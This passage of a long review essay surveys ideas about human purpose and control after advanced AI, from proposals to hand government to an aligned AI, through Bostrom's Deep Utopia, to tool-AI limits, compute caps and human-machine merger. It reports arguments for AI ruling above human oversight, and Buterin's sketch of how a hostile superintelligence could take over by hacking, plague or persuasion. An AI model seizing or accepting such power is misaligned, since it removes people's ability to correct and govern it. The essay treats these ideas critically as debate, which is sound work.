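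The earlier versions help explain the attraction. Once honest AIs command the army, it seems odd to leave lawmaking to corrupt politicians, and Alexander uses this thought to get from Kemalist AI to President Claude. By the same reasoning, if the AI president understands our interests better than we do, our instructions can only make things worse, so the best instruction is to use its own judgement.

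Alexander also argues that human control carries a risk that never goes away, because a dictator with a robot army has to win only once. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that human rule carries a 0.1% chance each year of a permanent dictatorship, which adds up to about 9.5% over a century. If there is only a 4% chance that we have misjudged the AI, and that mistake would be equally bad, handing over now is safer than never doing it.

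It does not follow that we should hand over government soon. With the same numbers, waiting ten years adds about one percentage point of risk. If testing during that time cut the chance of misjudging the AI from 4% to 2%, the wait would be worth it. People might also find ways to reduce the yearly risk, for example by dividing control over robot armies among many countries. And the calculation counts no loss from a successful handover, so it leaves out what opponents object to.

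What people would lose in a successful handover depends on what a fully aligned AI would do. It might give most decisions back and step in only to prevent disasters, which would be something like the Culture's referendums. This is probably the most attractive version of the idea, but people would still govern themselves only as long as the AI allowed it. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave whose kind master always lets him do as he pleases is still not free, because the master could change his mind. Alexander could answer that a fully aligned AI would not change its mind, but then all our security would depend on one judgement about its character, made by people less intelligent than it is.

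Treating the state as a service provider also works better for some services than others. We can check whether a robot collects the rubbish well because everyone agrees on what that means. But people disagree about whether to allow abortion, and a more efficient legislature would not settle the matter. An AI that arranged the world as it saw fit would have to pick a side or draw borders between the sides, and the losers could not hope to change the outcome at a later election.

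### Consent and the missing details

Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, published "Handing over humanity" in November, three weeks after moving to San Francisco. She describes someone at a large AI lab casually telling her that an AI god would end up ruling us. He did not prefer this outcome, but he could see no other option that left people alive. Parekh reports Teslo's rough estimate, based on conversations, that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the labs holds some version of this view, and that it is more common among people in core roles inside them.

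Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity comes in, and what democracy would mean afterwards. President Claude partly answers this, because amending the American constitution takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so Americans would at least have agreed. But an AI that arranges the whole world would also govern Nigerians, and Americans cannot consent for them. If the choice is permanent, it also binds people who are not yet born. Alexander says that we should be satisfied the AI is aligned before any handover, but Teslo doubts that we could ever establish this. It also matters who "we" are, since at present the people best placed to judge are the ones who built the AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, says that the public strongly dislikes the whole idea.

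Her other complaint is that concrete accounts of handover are hard to find, and she considers the staged handover in *AI 2040* the most concrete. The complaint is a little unfair to Alexander's weaker versions, since anyone can picture an AI running for president. It fits his God version very well, and more detail wouldn't help, because the proposal is to let the AI decide what happens. People could therefore agree to the procedure but not to the result. Voters also elect governments without knowing what those governments will have to deal with, but they accept the uncertainty because they can vote the government out.

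*Co získáme a o co přijdeme, když se dobrovolně vzdáme kontroly* ("What we gain and lose if we voluntarily give up control"), in the Czech weekly Respekt, illustrates this permanence by describing a red button that Americans can press. Pressing it would make China the first hyperpower, so far ahead that Americans would only vaguely understand what was going on there. In return, Americans would get new medicines, cheap energy and long lives of luxury, but they could never take back control. Alexander would probably reply that the example involves a foreign government with aims of its own, whereas a fully aligned AI would have only ours. That is a fair reply, but many people would hesitate even if they trusted China completely, which suggests that they value control as more than protection against bad rulers.

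### Whether anyone has another plan

In late November, Axios reported that executives at rival companies were criticising a view they considered common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Amodei replied angrily in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz prints in full in *Being Against Handoverism*. Amodei says that people have defended autocracy since ancient times by claiming that it makes better or faster decisions. He argues that even if this were true, we should not give up self-determination for efficiency, and that the same reasoning rules out government by AI. This answers Alexander directly, because it accepts that the AI might govern better and still rejects the handover.

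Amodei also says that people confuse handing government to AI with letting AI finish bigger tasks, such as designing a drug or writing a whole program. The distinction is reasonable but hard to apply. An AI that decides one disability benefit claim is doing a task, but it is making policy if it decides every claim and no official can follow its reasons. Amodei's own example of AI finance ministers, from the 2024 essay, is closer to governing than to writing software.

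His critics were not satisfied. Williams thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* mentions an old company slide, revealed in litigation, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Its main, more basic objection is that a democratic process would begin with whether to build AGI at all, which Amodei and a few others have already decided for everyone.

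Mowshowitz believes the disavowal but sees no plan behind it, writing in *AI #197* that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan." He opposes handover himself, but thinks that every alternative he knows of, except not building superintelligence, is either worse or would soon fail. One example he gives is the alternative favored by Boaz Barak, who wants to keep humans in control with the help of AI monitors and keep aligned AIs ahead of misaligned ones. That would require a limit on how fast AI improves, which Barak does not know how to set or enforce.

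A handover to AI could happen without anyone choosing it. In *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture that OpenAI published as his own opinion, Dean Ball argues that the competitive pressure behind the *stability* test could lead managers everywhere to let AI run their companies. Amodei's argument from self-determination applies to Alexander's proposal, in which people would have to hand over power knowingly, but not to the process Ball describes, which nobody would vote on.

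### Did ordinary people ever control history?

The journalist Kelsey Piper raises a different worry in "What happens if we build it and nobody dies?" She imagines that AI goes well and makes the world economy a hundred or even a thousand times larger, but concludes that most people would not have much to look forward to. She wants a future that people are eager to live in, not one they are "unhappily resigned to".

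Richard Hanania, a political commentator who considers Piper a good journalist, found the essay annoying. In his summary, she imagines wealth beyond our wildest dreams and thinks it "might kind of suck". Another objection, which also applies to Teslo, is that ordinary people never controlled history. If a farmer in 1300 had no influence over kings, plagues or prices, it is hard to say what his descendants would lose when an AI makes the decisions instead.

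This is true of most individuals, even in a democracy, where a single vote almost never decides anything. But voters do have influence together. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million. If 269 of his Florida voters had switched to Al Gore, Gore would have won. An AI that arranged the world as it saw fit would take away this collective influence.

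Ordinary people have also had influence without votes. About ten million Poles joined the trade union Solidarity in 1980 and 1981, and although the government banned it, the union negotiated with the government in 1989 and helped to end communist rule. Occasionally, one person has been enough to change events. In October 1962, Vasily Arkhipov, an officer aboard a Soviet submarine near Cuba, is said to have talked its captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Medieval farmers had much less power, but kings needed their taxes and sometimes had to give way, and the kings themselves were human. Under every government so far, however unequal, some people could change what happened next, and others could hope to replace them. God is the only one of Alexander's versions that clearly ends this for everybody.

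The objection works better against Piper than against Teslo. Many people with no influence over their rulers have had children, sung in choirs and looked forward to the harvest festival, so control over history can't be what makes a life worth living. But a farmer in 1300 also had to bring in the harvest or his family would go hungry, while in Piper's rich future nobody would go hungry because someone didn't work.

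## Deep Utopia: purpose when nothing needs doing

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who ran Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute until it closed in 2024, has written the fullest account of what could give people purpose if AI did all the necessary work. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) assumes that AI goes well, unlike in his earlier book *Superintelligence* (2014), which was about AI going wrong. Most of *Deep Utopia* consists of lectures by a fictional Bostrom, and a dean cuts off the last one before he can reveal the meaning of life. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, warns readers not to expect a single thesis with a systematic defence. Bostrom still answers the *purpose* test, in much more detail than the company essays do.

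### From useless jobs to useless effort

Bostrom calls his setting a solved world, where people have developed superintelligence safely and used it well, and nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Not every wish comes true there. In the podcast interview *The path to utopia* (Clearer Thinking, 2024), he points out that two billionaires can't both own the world's longest yacht. But neither could get a longer one by working harder.

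Suppose a woman training for a marathon runs before work, partly to stay healthy. In what Bostrom calls shallow redundancy, AI has taken people's jobs, so she can train all day, but she still has to train to get fit. Bostrom thinks people could cope with losing their jobs by building a "leisure culture" that educates them for hobbies, art, sport and conversation.

In deep redundancy, effort outside work is no longer useful either. Tiny machines condition her body while she sleeps, so a morning run doesn't make her any fitter. If she wants to speak Italian at a race in Rome, AI can edit the language into her brain. This technology could take a long time to arrive, and until then she would have to study. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom explains that the AI would have to read up to trillions of synapses, work out what they encode, and change them without disturbing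 what she already knows.

Deep redundancy also extends to raising children, as Ginevra Davis discusses in her Arena Magazine review, *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*. If an AI nanny is more responsive than any parent, and even has the right kind of flaws, then what Bostrom calls "D.I.Y. parenting" always does the child some harm, even if that is only a slightly worse evening because a father insisted on reading the bedtime story himself.

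Finally, people might gain autopotency, Bostrom's word for full control over their own minds and bodies. The runner could give herself a champion's legs, make herself feel the satisfaction of having finished a run, or remove her interest in running.

Most of this goes well beyond cognitive dominance, where AI could write the perfect training plan but she would still have to run the miles. Shallow redundancy is much closer to cognitive dominance, and there is some evidence about how people handle it. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) reviews studies of people without jobs and finds that their wellbeing depends more on whether they chose their situation than on whether they work. In a poll it cites, 67% of respondents said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity, a more pessimistic view than these studies seem to support.

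However, this research offers less reassurance than it may seem to. An accountant who retires at 60 could usually have kept working. Once AI does the accounts better and for less, no one can choose to be an accountant whom clients need, so everyone's position is more like a laid-off worker's than a retiree's. The retirees in such studies also live among people who work, and some spend their days looking after those people's children.

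### Five defences against emptiness

The Independent reports that Bostrom offers "five rings of defence" against futility. Each one adds something that the previous ones lack.

Bostrom begins with pleasure, which he calls intellectually uninteresting but possibly the most important thing. He suspects that people who sneer at it would change their minds if they could try the pleasures advanced technology might offer. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander treats pleasure as utopia's guaranteed minimum, because people who find nothing else to do can still live in perfect bliss. Technology could also supply a feeling of deep meaning, much as some drugs already do, so the worry is that people's feelings would be unwarranted, rather than that they would feel empty. For example, a childless man who feels the joy of a first child's birth while walking through a wood has nothing to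 be joyful about. The philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar point in 1974 with an imaginary machine that gives people any experience they like, and many readers would refuse to plug in for life.

The second defence is the texture of experience, meaning that people take pleasure in something that deserves it, such as a great painting, an elegant proof or a good person. Over a very long life people might run out of such things, but Bostrom replies that some pleasures renew themselves. You may find nothing new in Shakespeare after a few decades of study, but your 162,330th cup of tea, on your 200th birthday, could be as good as one you drank a century earlier. A harder problem is that people would still only be spectators. *Automation and Utopia* (Danaher, 2019) lists five ways automation threatens human flourishing, one of which is that it turns us into "moral patients", who receive wellbeing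 but do not bring about change.

So Bostrom adds activity for its own sake, like dancing or walking the dog. This keeps people active, but fewer activities qualify than one might expect. Davis notes Bostrom's finding that many things we consider valuable in themselves are partly means to something else, and lose their appeal once they no longer serve that purpose. A gardener might stop digging if the next bed produced the same tomatoes without it. But hobby gardeners already keep growing tomatoes that they could buy for less.

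The fourth defence is artificial purpose. Nobody needs a ball to go into eighteen holes, but a golfer can adopt that as a goal and make it part of the goal to use only a club. The golfer then has something to practise for and to fail at. The obvious complaint is that the golfer made the goal up.

The fifth, sociocultural entanglement, answers this complaint by finding purposes in other people. If a friend you care about wants you to do something yourself, you can't give her what she wants by having a machine do it. Traditions can work the same way, since a community that built robots to perform its rituals would not have kept the tradition going. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom, gives the example of a best man who has AI write his wedding speech. The couple may be disappointed however good the speech is.

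This defence depends on people continuing to want things from one another. One of Greenberg's friends told him that she would still rather discuss her problems with him than with an AI, but that this isn't true of all her friends.

Bostrom expects further reasons for action to emerge once the urgent ones have gone. These include honouring one's ancestors and giving one's life a beautiful shape. He compares them to stars, which are there all day but we can't see until the sun sets. He could be right, but nobody can check this while urgent reasons remain.

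Whether all this amounts to a meaningful life depends partly on what meaning is. Hammerton describes Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life must be directed at the good in a way that produces value. On that theory, no one's life would be meaningful if human effort were redundant. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating the good isn't enough, and offers a theory on which it can be. Hammerton finds that theory plausible but complains that Bostrom does not defend it against its rivals. Bostrom also suggests that immense pleasure and beauty might make up for lost meaning, but he does not explain how to weigh them against it. That is a serious gap, since someone deciding whether to want this future needs to know whether the pleasure and beauty would be worth the loss of meaning.

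### A life of games

The idea that people in utopia would play games is older than Bostrom's book. Suits (1978), in the dialogue *The Grasshopper*, defines playing a game as "a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Running a marathon fits this definition. The runner's goal is to reach a line 42 kilometres away, and she accepts rules that forbid more efficient ways of getting there, such as taking a bus, because they make reaching it hard.

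Suits imagines a world where people can have a house or a complete scientific theory by snapping their fingers. The Grasshopper argues that they would eventually go back to carpentry for the challenge, making house-building a game. In *From golf to Grand Theft Auto, why do we love playing games?*, Hurka (2019) explains what would be good about this. When someone cures a disease, the cure is valuable, and so is the achievement of doing something difficult. A game has only the second kind of value. Hurka thinks that is still worth a great deal, but adds that pleasure, understanding and love also matter.

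His distinction also shows what people would lose. A mathematician who proves a theorem that AI proved last year has done something just as hard as before, but has not told the world anything new. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports Gregory Conti's fear that AI will destroy the achievements through which people develop their abilities and find a vocation. The paper itself is more hopeful, because solving one problem often reveals others that nobody could have stated before. Chace, reviewing *Deep Utopia*, likewise doubts that we will ever run out of problems. But new problems would not restore the first kind of value if AI solved them before people did.

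Christopher Yorke, another philosopher, doubts that any games could keep people interested. According to John Danaher's blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), Yorke argues that people with endless time would master games of skill such as chess and get bored. Games that could hold their attention would have to be very unlike ours, and we can't sensibly aim for a way of life we can't picture. Danaher replies that people could enjoy a game until they solved it and then start another, and that humans might not be able to learn a solution stored in a computer. The second reply works as long as human minds stay roughly as they are. With autopotency, people could learn the solution in a moment, so they would have to choose not to in order to keep the game interesting.

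Danaher wants people to embrace such a life. *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher, 2019) argues that machines will cut the link between human effort and good results, even in science and charity, so we should leave most of that work to them and withdraw into games, family and friendship. Danaher considers games trivial because winning does not make the world better, but the skills, friendships and frustration that players gain from them are real. Without the pressure to earn money, people could also try to meet a craft's own standards, like a carpenter who planes the back of a drawer that no customer will see. In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher calls this a virtual utopia and prefers it to merging people with machines.

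Danaher opens the chapter with the *hikikomori*, roughly half a million young Japanese who have shut themselves away at home. He admits that many people regard this as a serious mental health condition, but he also treats their withdrawal as a possible clue to a good life. The comparison is unflattering to his utopia, and perhaps unfair, since people there would have company. But they would lack influence outside the game. They would rely on machines for food, electricity and the servers their worlds run on, and Danaher simply assumes that they would get a fair share. Even a champion in a virtual world might have little or no say over whether its servers stay on.

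### Real stakes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who objected that the humans in Banks's Culture are hangers-on, condensed his Fun Theory blog posts into *31 Laws of Fun* in 2009. The list offers advice to anyone trying to imagine a world worth living in. One law is that life should not be a string of episodes without long-term consequences, because playing one video game after another does not make a life story, however good each game is.

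He accepts that a good world will have few victims left to rescue, and thinks that people there could care about friends, truth and shared projects instead. He was not asking for wars or famines, but he thinks mistakes should still hurt in proportion to how bad they are. Touching a hot stove might give you a painful blister, but glancing away from the road for two seconds should not put you in a wheelchair for life.

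Another law is that people should plan their own futures, without a greater power choreographing them. Yudkowsky suggests designing a good set of stable rules, the same for everyone, and then not adjusting individual lives. This conflicts with Bostrom's idea that AI could design tasks and challenges to suit us. Suppose an AI picks a race for the runner that will test her but not defeat her. She does the running, but the AI has more or less decided that she will finish. Under Yudkowsky's rules, she could enter a race that is too hard for her and drop out after 30 kilometres.

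He also warns that an easy way around a challenge makes it feel less real, even to someone who refuses to take it. If he is right, willpower can't fix this problem with artificial purpose. A climber who could teleport to safety at any moment is not in the same situation as Edmund Hillary in 1953, even if she promises herself she won't do it. Bostrom briefly suggests zones where the technology does not work, so that a climber who falls there really dies. Alexander likes this idea more than anything else in the book, and wonders what should happen when someone with a broken leg shouts from a crevasse that they regret their choice.

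### When a helper could do it at once

More generally, the objection is that a purpose may not be real if a more capable helper could achieve it instantly, or if somebody arranged it to give you a purpose. These two claims need separate answers.

Sport is a good reply to the first half. Cars have been faster than runners for over a century, but people still enter marathons because they want to run the distance themselves. Bostrom's helper can't do that for them, even if it can take them to the finish line.

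Chess is a closer comparison because it is a contest of thinking. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a free phone program can now beat anyone. People still play, and Chess.com passed 100 million members in December 2022. Two years later, 18-year-old Gukesh Dommaraju won the world title when Ding Liren blundered in the final game. Spectators with a chess program knew at once that Ding was losing, while Gukesh took a moment to notice. That did not spoil the match, and for many of them it was probably the most exciting moment. However, the players were not allowed to consult a program. In correspondence chess, where they are, almost all top-level games are now drawn.

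So being worse than a machine does not by itself make an activity pointless. But chess players live in a world where other things still need doing. A nurse who plays chess after her shift is in a different position from someone who has only chess, and the best players also earn money and fame from the game. Chess shows that one pastime can survive after machines become better at it, but Suits makes the stronger claim that games could fill a whole life.

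Alexander is not sure that even sport would survive. He imagines that scientists understand genes and training so well that a computer can predict exactly how much you will be able to lift in two years. The winner would be whoever missed the fewest training sessions, and the favourite might lose the gold medal by going to his mother's funeral. This predictability would threaten professional sport, because its audience wants suspense. Amateur sport is safer, since almost everyone who starts the London Marathon already knows that they will not win.

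Whether the second half of the objection holds depends in large part on why somebody set up the purpose. Alexander pictures a person who pledges to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest, so that the friend has a reason to climb it. He understandably finds this gimmicky. If the pledge exists only to give the friend something to do, the friend could help just as well by persuading the person to drop it. A woman who would love her brother to sing at her wedding is different, because she wants to hear him sing. Nobody invented her wish for his benefit, and a better singer would not satisfy it.

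Promises may be the strongest case. Suppose the runner promised her dying grandmother that she would run the grandmother's favourite race once in her memory. If she sends a robot, she breaks the promise, however good the robot is. Autopotency weakens many purposes of this kind, because a living friend who could delete her own disappointment in a second has less of a claim on anyone's time. It doesn't weaken this one, because the grandmother is dead and can't change her mind.

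Something similar is true of parents. Bostrom told Bi that something of value would be lost if a perfect robot copy secretly replaced a parent, even if nobody ever noticed, because the child's relationship was with that parent. That doesn't settle who should do each task. If a child has a fever, what matters is the right dose, and a father who insists on working it out himself is putting his own sense of purpose first. But if the child wants *him* at the school play, AI can't go instead. His choice changes something they both care about, so he has a small amount of meaningful agency that no advance in AI removes, though it doesn't extend to how the school is run.

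### The politics that Bostrom sets aside

Bostrom says he leaves out how to align AI, how to govern it, and how to treat digital minds. He thinks most people should work on those problems, but that somebody should also ask "What then?" That is a reasonable way to divide the work, but several of his purposes depend on the politics he leaves out. A fair race in a world of engineered bodies needs someone to define an unfair advantage and check for it, which Alexander thinks might take a kind of Luddite surveillance state. The zones without technology raise the question of whether parents may bring up children in them. Alexander mentions politics as another source of purpose, one that Bostrom barely touches. Questions like these would give people plenty to argue about, but the arguments would be more than a pastime only if their conclusions changed the rules.

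Other reviewers doubt the book's starting point. In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson finds it quite unlikely that creatures like him would stay rich, at peace and in full control of such a world for long. He argued in 2009 that shared laws could protect human property among capable machines, but staying in control requires much more than keeping property. He also thinks Bostrom's list reflects the tastes of Western academics and includes little about honour, conquest or having countless descendants. Davis thinks people who could change themselves so completely would want to, and that the inhabitants of a solved world would mostly not be human. If so, Bostrom explains how humans could fill their days in a world where most of them would have chosen to become something else.

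Suits was less confident about his utopia than his admirers sometimes are. Near the end of the dialogue, the Grasshopper has a vision of the utopia's downfall. Some inhabitants decide that if their lives are only games, they are hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than those built by computers, and that scientific problems solved long ago need solving again. Then they win over their neighbours and pass laws against using the computers.

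## Keeping AI a tool or enhancing humans to keep up

In the Grasshopper's vision, people outlaw the computers only after the computers have left them nothing to do. Several writers on AI would set a limit much earlier, while human work still matters. Others would instead raise human abilities through brain implants and a gradual merger with machines. Both approaches aim to keep AI from surpassing people at every cognitive task. If either succeeds, human judgement will still add something, and people will have a real reason to consult it.

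### Life with tools, and life with defences

The Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* (2025) consists of two scenarios of this kind, which Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote after interviewing researchers and technologists. Erkers presented both at Duvenaud's workshop in July 2025, so he had heard about them when he said that nobody had proposed a plausible trajectory.

In the Tool AI scenario, AI systems are advanced but controllable, often narrow, and speed up progress without replacing human judgement. A chemist might ask for molecules that could block a virus, get a ranked list with reasons, and choose which ones to make. The AI would not order the ingredients or start a trial. People could still lose their jobs, since one lawyer with excellent tools may do the work of ten. The scenario includes national and regional funds that own shares in AI infrastructure, robots and automated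 factories, and pay dividends to citizens.

The other scenario is about small communities that can look after themselves. Neighbourhoods own solar panels and batteries that earn money by balancing the electricity grid, and can disconnect from it during a blackout. Container farms and seed co-operatives back up large-scale agriculture. Scientists divide their careers between universities, open-source projects and companies. One reader of the Foresight Institute's announcement objected that storing several days of electricity in batteries is still too expensive, and that most scientists would rather specialise. Even in the scenario itself, rich communities could afford days of backup power while poorer ones stayed vulnerable.

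This second scenario is called d/acc, a term Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, introduced in his November 2023 essay "My Techno-Optimism". It stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that protect more than they harm, without putting anyone in charge of everyone's safety. Buterin argues that free societies do best where defence is easy, because people who are easy to attack need a protector, who may never leave.

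Buterin (2025), in *d/acc: one year later*, imagines a dangerous new virus in 2042. A day after scientists identify its sequence, people can download an update that lets their pocket air testers detect it. Someone with an immune condition has an AI assistant, running on their own device, that recommends only the venues with the safest air. Most people do nothing at first. About 60% of them wear a mask if the tester beeps and stay at home if infected. Because buildings already filter their air, that is enough to end the outbreak within two months.

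This story does better on the *role* test than most of the company essays because people's choices decide the outcome. If far fewer had worn masks, the virus would have kept spreading. But the AI in the story mostly picks restaurants. No AI in this version of 2042 seems able to run the city's health department better than its staff, so the story shows good technology in a world where AI lacks cognitive dominance.

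Buterin lists three ways a hostile superintelligence might take over: hacking our computers, releasing a plague, or convincing us to trust it or to distrust each other. He matches each with a type of defence. An air filter works whether a human or an AI designed the virus, but defending people against persuasion is harder. Buterin likes Community Notes, the feature on X that favours corrections approved by users from across the political spectrum. If AI persuades better than any human, though, it might win over users on every side.

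### The combination Aguirre would forbid

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, is more precise about what not to build. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) breaks AGI down into autonomy, generality and intelligence, meaning how independently a system acts, how many kinds of task it can do, and how well it does them. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is excellent at one task. A chatbot might answer hard questions on any subject but take no actions. Aguirre would allow all of these, with stricter rules for systems that combine two of the properties. He would forbid any system that has all three at or above the level of top human experts, at least until people can show they could control it.

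He would rely mainly on a cap on computation, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetical operations. Nobody could use more than 10²⁷ FLOP in total to produce an AI's output, including training, and no AI could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP a second. The limit on the total was higher than anyone had used by March 2025. The speed limit matches his rough estimate of how fast OpenAI's o3 model would have had to run to solve a set of abstract puzzles as quickly as a person. He thinks o3 used 10²¹ to 10²² operations on a puzzle that takes a competent human 10 to 100 seconds, so matching the human would take about 10²⁰ a second.

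Enforcement would rely on advanced chips, because very few companies can make them. ASML alone builds the machines that etch them, and TSMC manufactures the vast majority. A chip could be designed to stop working unless its licence is renewed, or to connect only to other approved chips. Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely by timing its replies. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that returns a signed message within that time must be less than about 150 kilometres away.

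Aguirre would also make developers of a system with all three properties strictly liable, so they would have to pay for any damage it caused even if they had been careful, as companies that transport explosives do. Some executives could face criminal charges. A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow or passive. Buterin would rather make users liable first, since they decide what the AI does, and he hopes this would push companies towards building "mecha suits for the human mind". He also suggests making the owners of hacked equipment liable, which would give a hospital or laboratory a strong reason to secure its computers before an AI broke in.

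### Why a tool might not stay a tool

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. It would calculate the best action and explain it, then leave a human to carry it out. The best-known reply is Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), which argues that people will keep replacing such tools with AI agents, which act on their own.

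Part of Branwen's case is an economic argument that others had made before. A human who approves every step soon becomes the slowest part of the process. Suppose an AI takes an eight-hour day to design a circuit, and an engineer takes another day to check it. If the AI becomes a thousand times faster, the company still needs just over a day for each circuit, while a rival that skips the check needs about half a minute. Skipping the check would once have doubled the company's speed, but now it would make the company about a thousand times faster. The temptation to skip it grows as AI improves, even if the engineer still catches some mistakes.

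Branwen adds that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An AI that can choose which experiment to run, what to look up and how long to work on a problem will learn more than one that waits for somebody to give it data. An agent can also act as a tool by only answering questions, so the ability to act should not make it worse, provided it has learned when not to act.

By late 2026 the economic prediction has largely come true. The leading companies sell agents that write and run code, use websites and work for hours between instructions. They do this because it makes business sense and users want it, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Armies feel similar pressure. Branwen describes how American officials insisted that they would never use fully autonomous drones, but by 2019 were discussing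 autonomous weapons that people would only audit afterwards.

The evidence about intelligence is less direct. Aguirre notes that GPT-4o scored 56% on a test of PhD-level science questions. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3, which learned more by trial and error and worked through problems at length before answering, scored 78% and 88%. This supports Branwen's claim that AI does better when it can direct its own thinking. But the newer models were still only answering questions, so their scores don't show that the best AI must be free to act in the world.

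Agents have not made human checking pointless either. Judging by Epoch's tests, a company that dropped its reviewers today would often get worse work. Branwen was right about the direction, but how long people remain useful as checkers depends on how soon AI can do the work as well without them.

It is also very easy to turn a tool into an agent. A short program can prompt a model for the next step, carry it out, feed back the result and repeat. Aguirre admits that it may be hard to build a very general and capable AI that nobody could easily make autonomous. He suggests training models that are poor at planning, or that avoid answering questions about what to do. Either restriction would make the AI less useful, which would give users a reason to look for one without it.

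### Whether the limits would hold

Governments have agreed to limit some technologies, including nuclear and biological weapons, and most countries prohibit human cloning. Aguirre points out that armies have not bred cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, although this is probably possible. But he concedes that they chose not to, and that the world has a poor record of stopping major powers from developing something they badly want. A ban on superintelligence would therefore need both the United States and China to decide they don't want it.

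Aguirre thinks they have a selfish reason to decide this, because whoever built superintelligence would lose power to it. He compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws required everyone to do what the fern wants, the fern could not follow what the company was doing. This argument would not persuade a government that believed it had solved alignment. It also doesn't apply to weaker agents, which do make their users more powerful. Companies are most eager to sell those agents.

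Hardware controls look more promising, but they become less effective as algorithms improve. Aguirre cites a study that found the computation needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If other AI improved at that rate, after five years developers could do things under a fixed cap that once required almost 100 times as much computation. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap until it covered computers that ordinary people own.

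Buterin also calls his own proposals, liability and hardware controls, stopgaps, because he thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today. If liability proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would need signatures from three international bodies every week to keep running. Each signature would work for all of the chips or none, so no government could quietly exempt its own army.

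In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) also favor building tools that increase people's autonomy rather than building agents. But they trace the problem to an economy devoted to growth, which they argue rewards profit and speed over safety. They would treat AI as a commons and cap the resources it uses. This might weaken the commercial pressure to build agents, but it would do less about the military pressure, because countries that had given up on growth could still fear one another.

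Another defence of limits is that people would give up little. Aguirre believes Tool AI could provide almost everything people want from AGI. AlphaFold is a good example, since biologists worldwide use its predictions and it has no goals of its own. But Amodei's compressed century relies on agents, so medicine would probably advance more slowly with tools alone, and some people would die of diseases that agents could have helped cure. The delay might be smaller than the difference in thinking speed suggests, because agents would also have to wait for cells to grow.

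### Merging with the machines

In his 2023 essay, Buterin argued that someone will eventually build superintelligence unless a world government can monitor everyone who has a powerful enough computer. He considered letting many AIs balance one another but doubted that the balance would last. The largest program's share of the Ethereum network had fallen from over 70% to under 45%, but only because people worked deliberately to prevent any one program from dominating. He feared that even a stable balance among superintelligent AIs would leave humans as their pets.

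Buterin therefore wants humans to become part of the superintelligence, in three stages. People would begin with AI tools that respond to them constantly, like an image editor in which the artist and the AI take turns improving a picture. Virtual reality, sensors that read muscle signals, and brain-computer interfaces would then shorten the time between a thought and the machine's response from seconds to milliseconds. Finally, people and machines would join so closely that they formed a single intelligence, and some people might upload their minds to computers. Humans would supply the intentions throughout, so they would have less reason to let an AI make the plans.

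Brain implants have a long way to go. In 2023 a paralysed woman used an experimental one to communicate at 62 words a minute, less than half the speed of ordinary conversation. Biological enhancement could take longer still. If doctors learned tomorrow how to edit embryos for higher intelligence, the first of those children could not work as researchers for over twenty years, which is far too late if Lifland and colleagues' forecast for AI is even roughly right.

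Chess shows why even a perfect implant might not be enough. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament that allowed any combination of people and computers. They finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers, because they were very good at deciding which program to trust. Many people took this as a model for the future of work, in which humans and machines would achieve more together than either could alone.

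The partnership between chess players and computers did not stay equal for long. According to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, grandmasters at first chose most of their own moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players were leaving most of the game to their programs and choosing among the suggested moves. From around 2007, teams increasingly won because an opposing human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. People's main remaining contribution was preparing openings in advance.

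So within about ten years of Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, the human had often become the weak part of a human-computer team. People could still contribute then, because a player who spoiled some games might have helped in others, and preparing openings was useful work. The draws in top-level correspondence chess suggest that people can now add very little.

A brain implant would have prevented the misclicks, but a player could still have overruled the program at the wrong moment, because the implant would not have improved the player's judgement. Anyone who merges with an AI that thinks a thousand times faster faces the same problem. If the biological brain has to approve each decision, the pair will be slow and will sometimes choose badly. If the machine decides and the brain only feels involved, the person is much like a pedestrian pressing a disconnected crossing button.

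Uploading would avoid this by replacing the brain, since a mind on a computer could run faster and edit itself. Philosophers have long disputed whether it would still be the same person, and someone who thinks it would be a copy has no reason to be glad that the copy has influence. People who refuse to merge would be no better off than if AI had outgrown everyone. Buterin worries about devices that can write to people's minds and about powerful people getting them first, so he wants open-source developers to lead the work. That might make the devices cheaper and easier to trust, but it would not give any influence to people who refuse them.

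### Declining the premise

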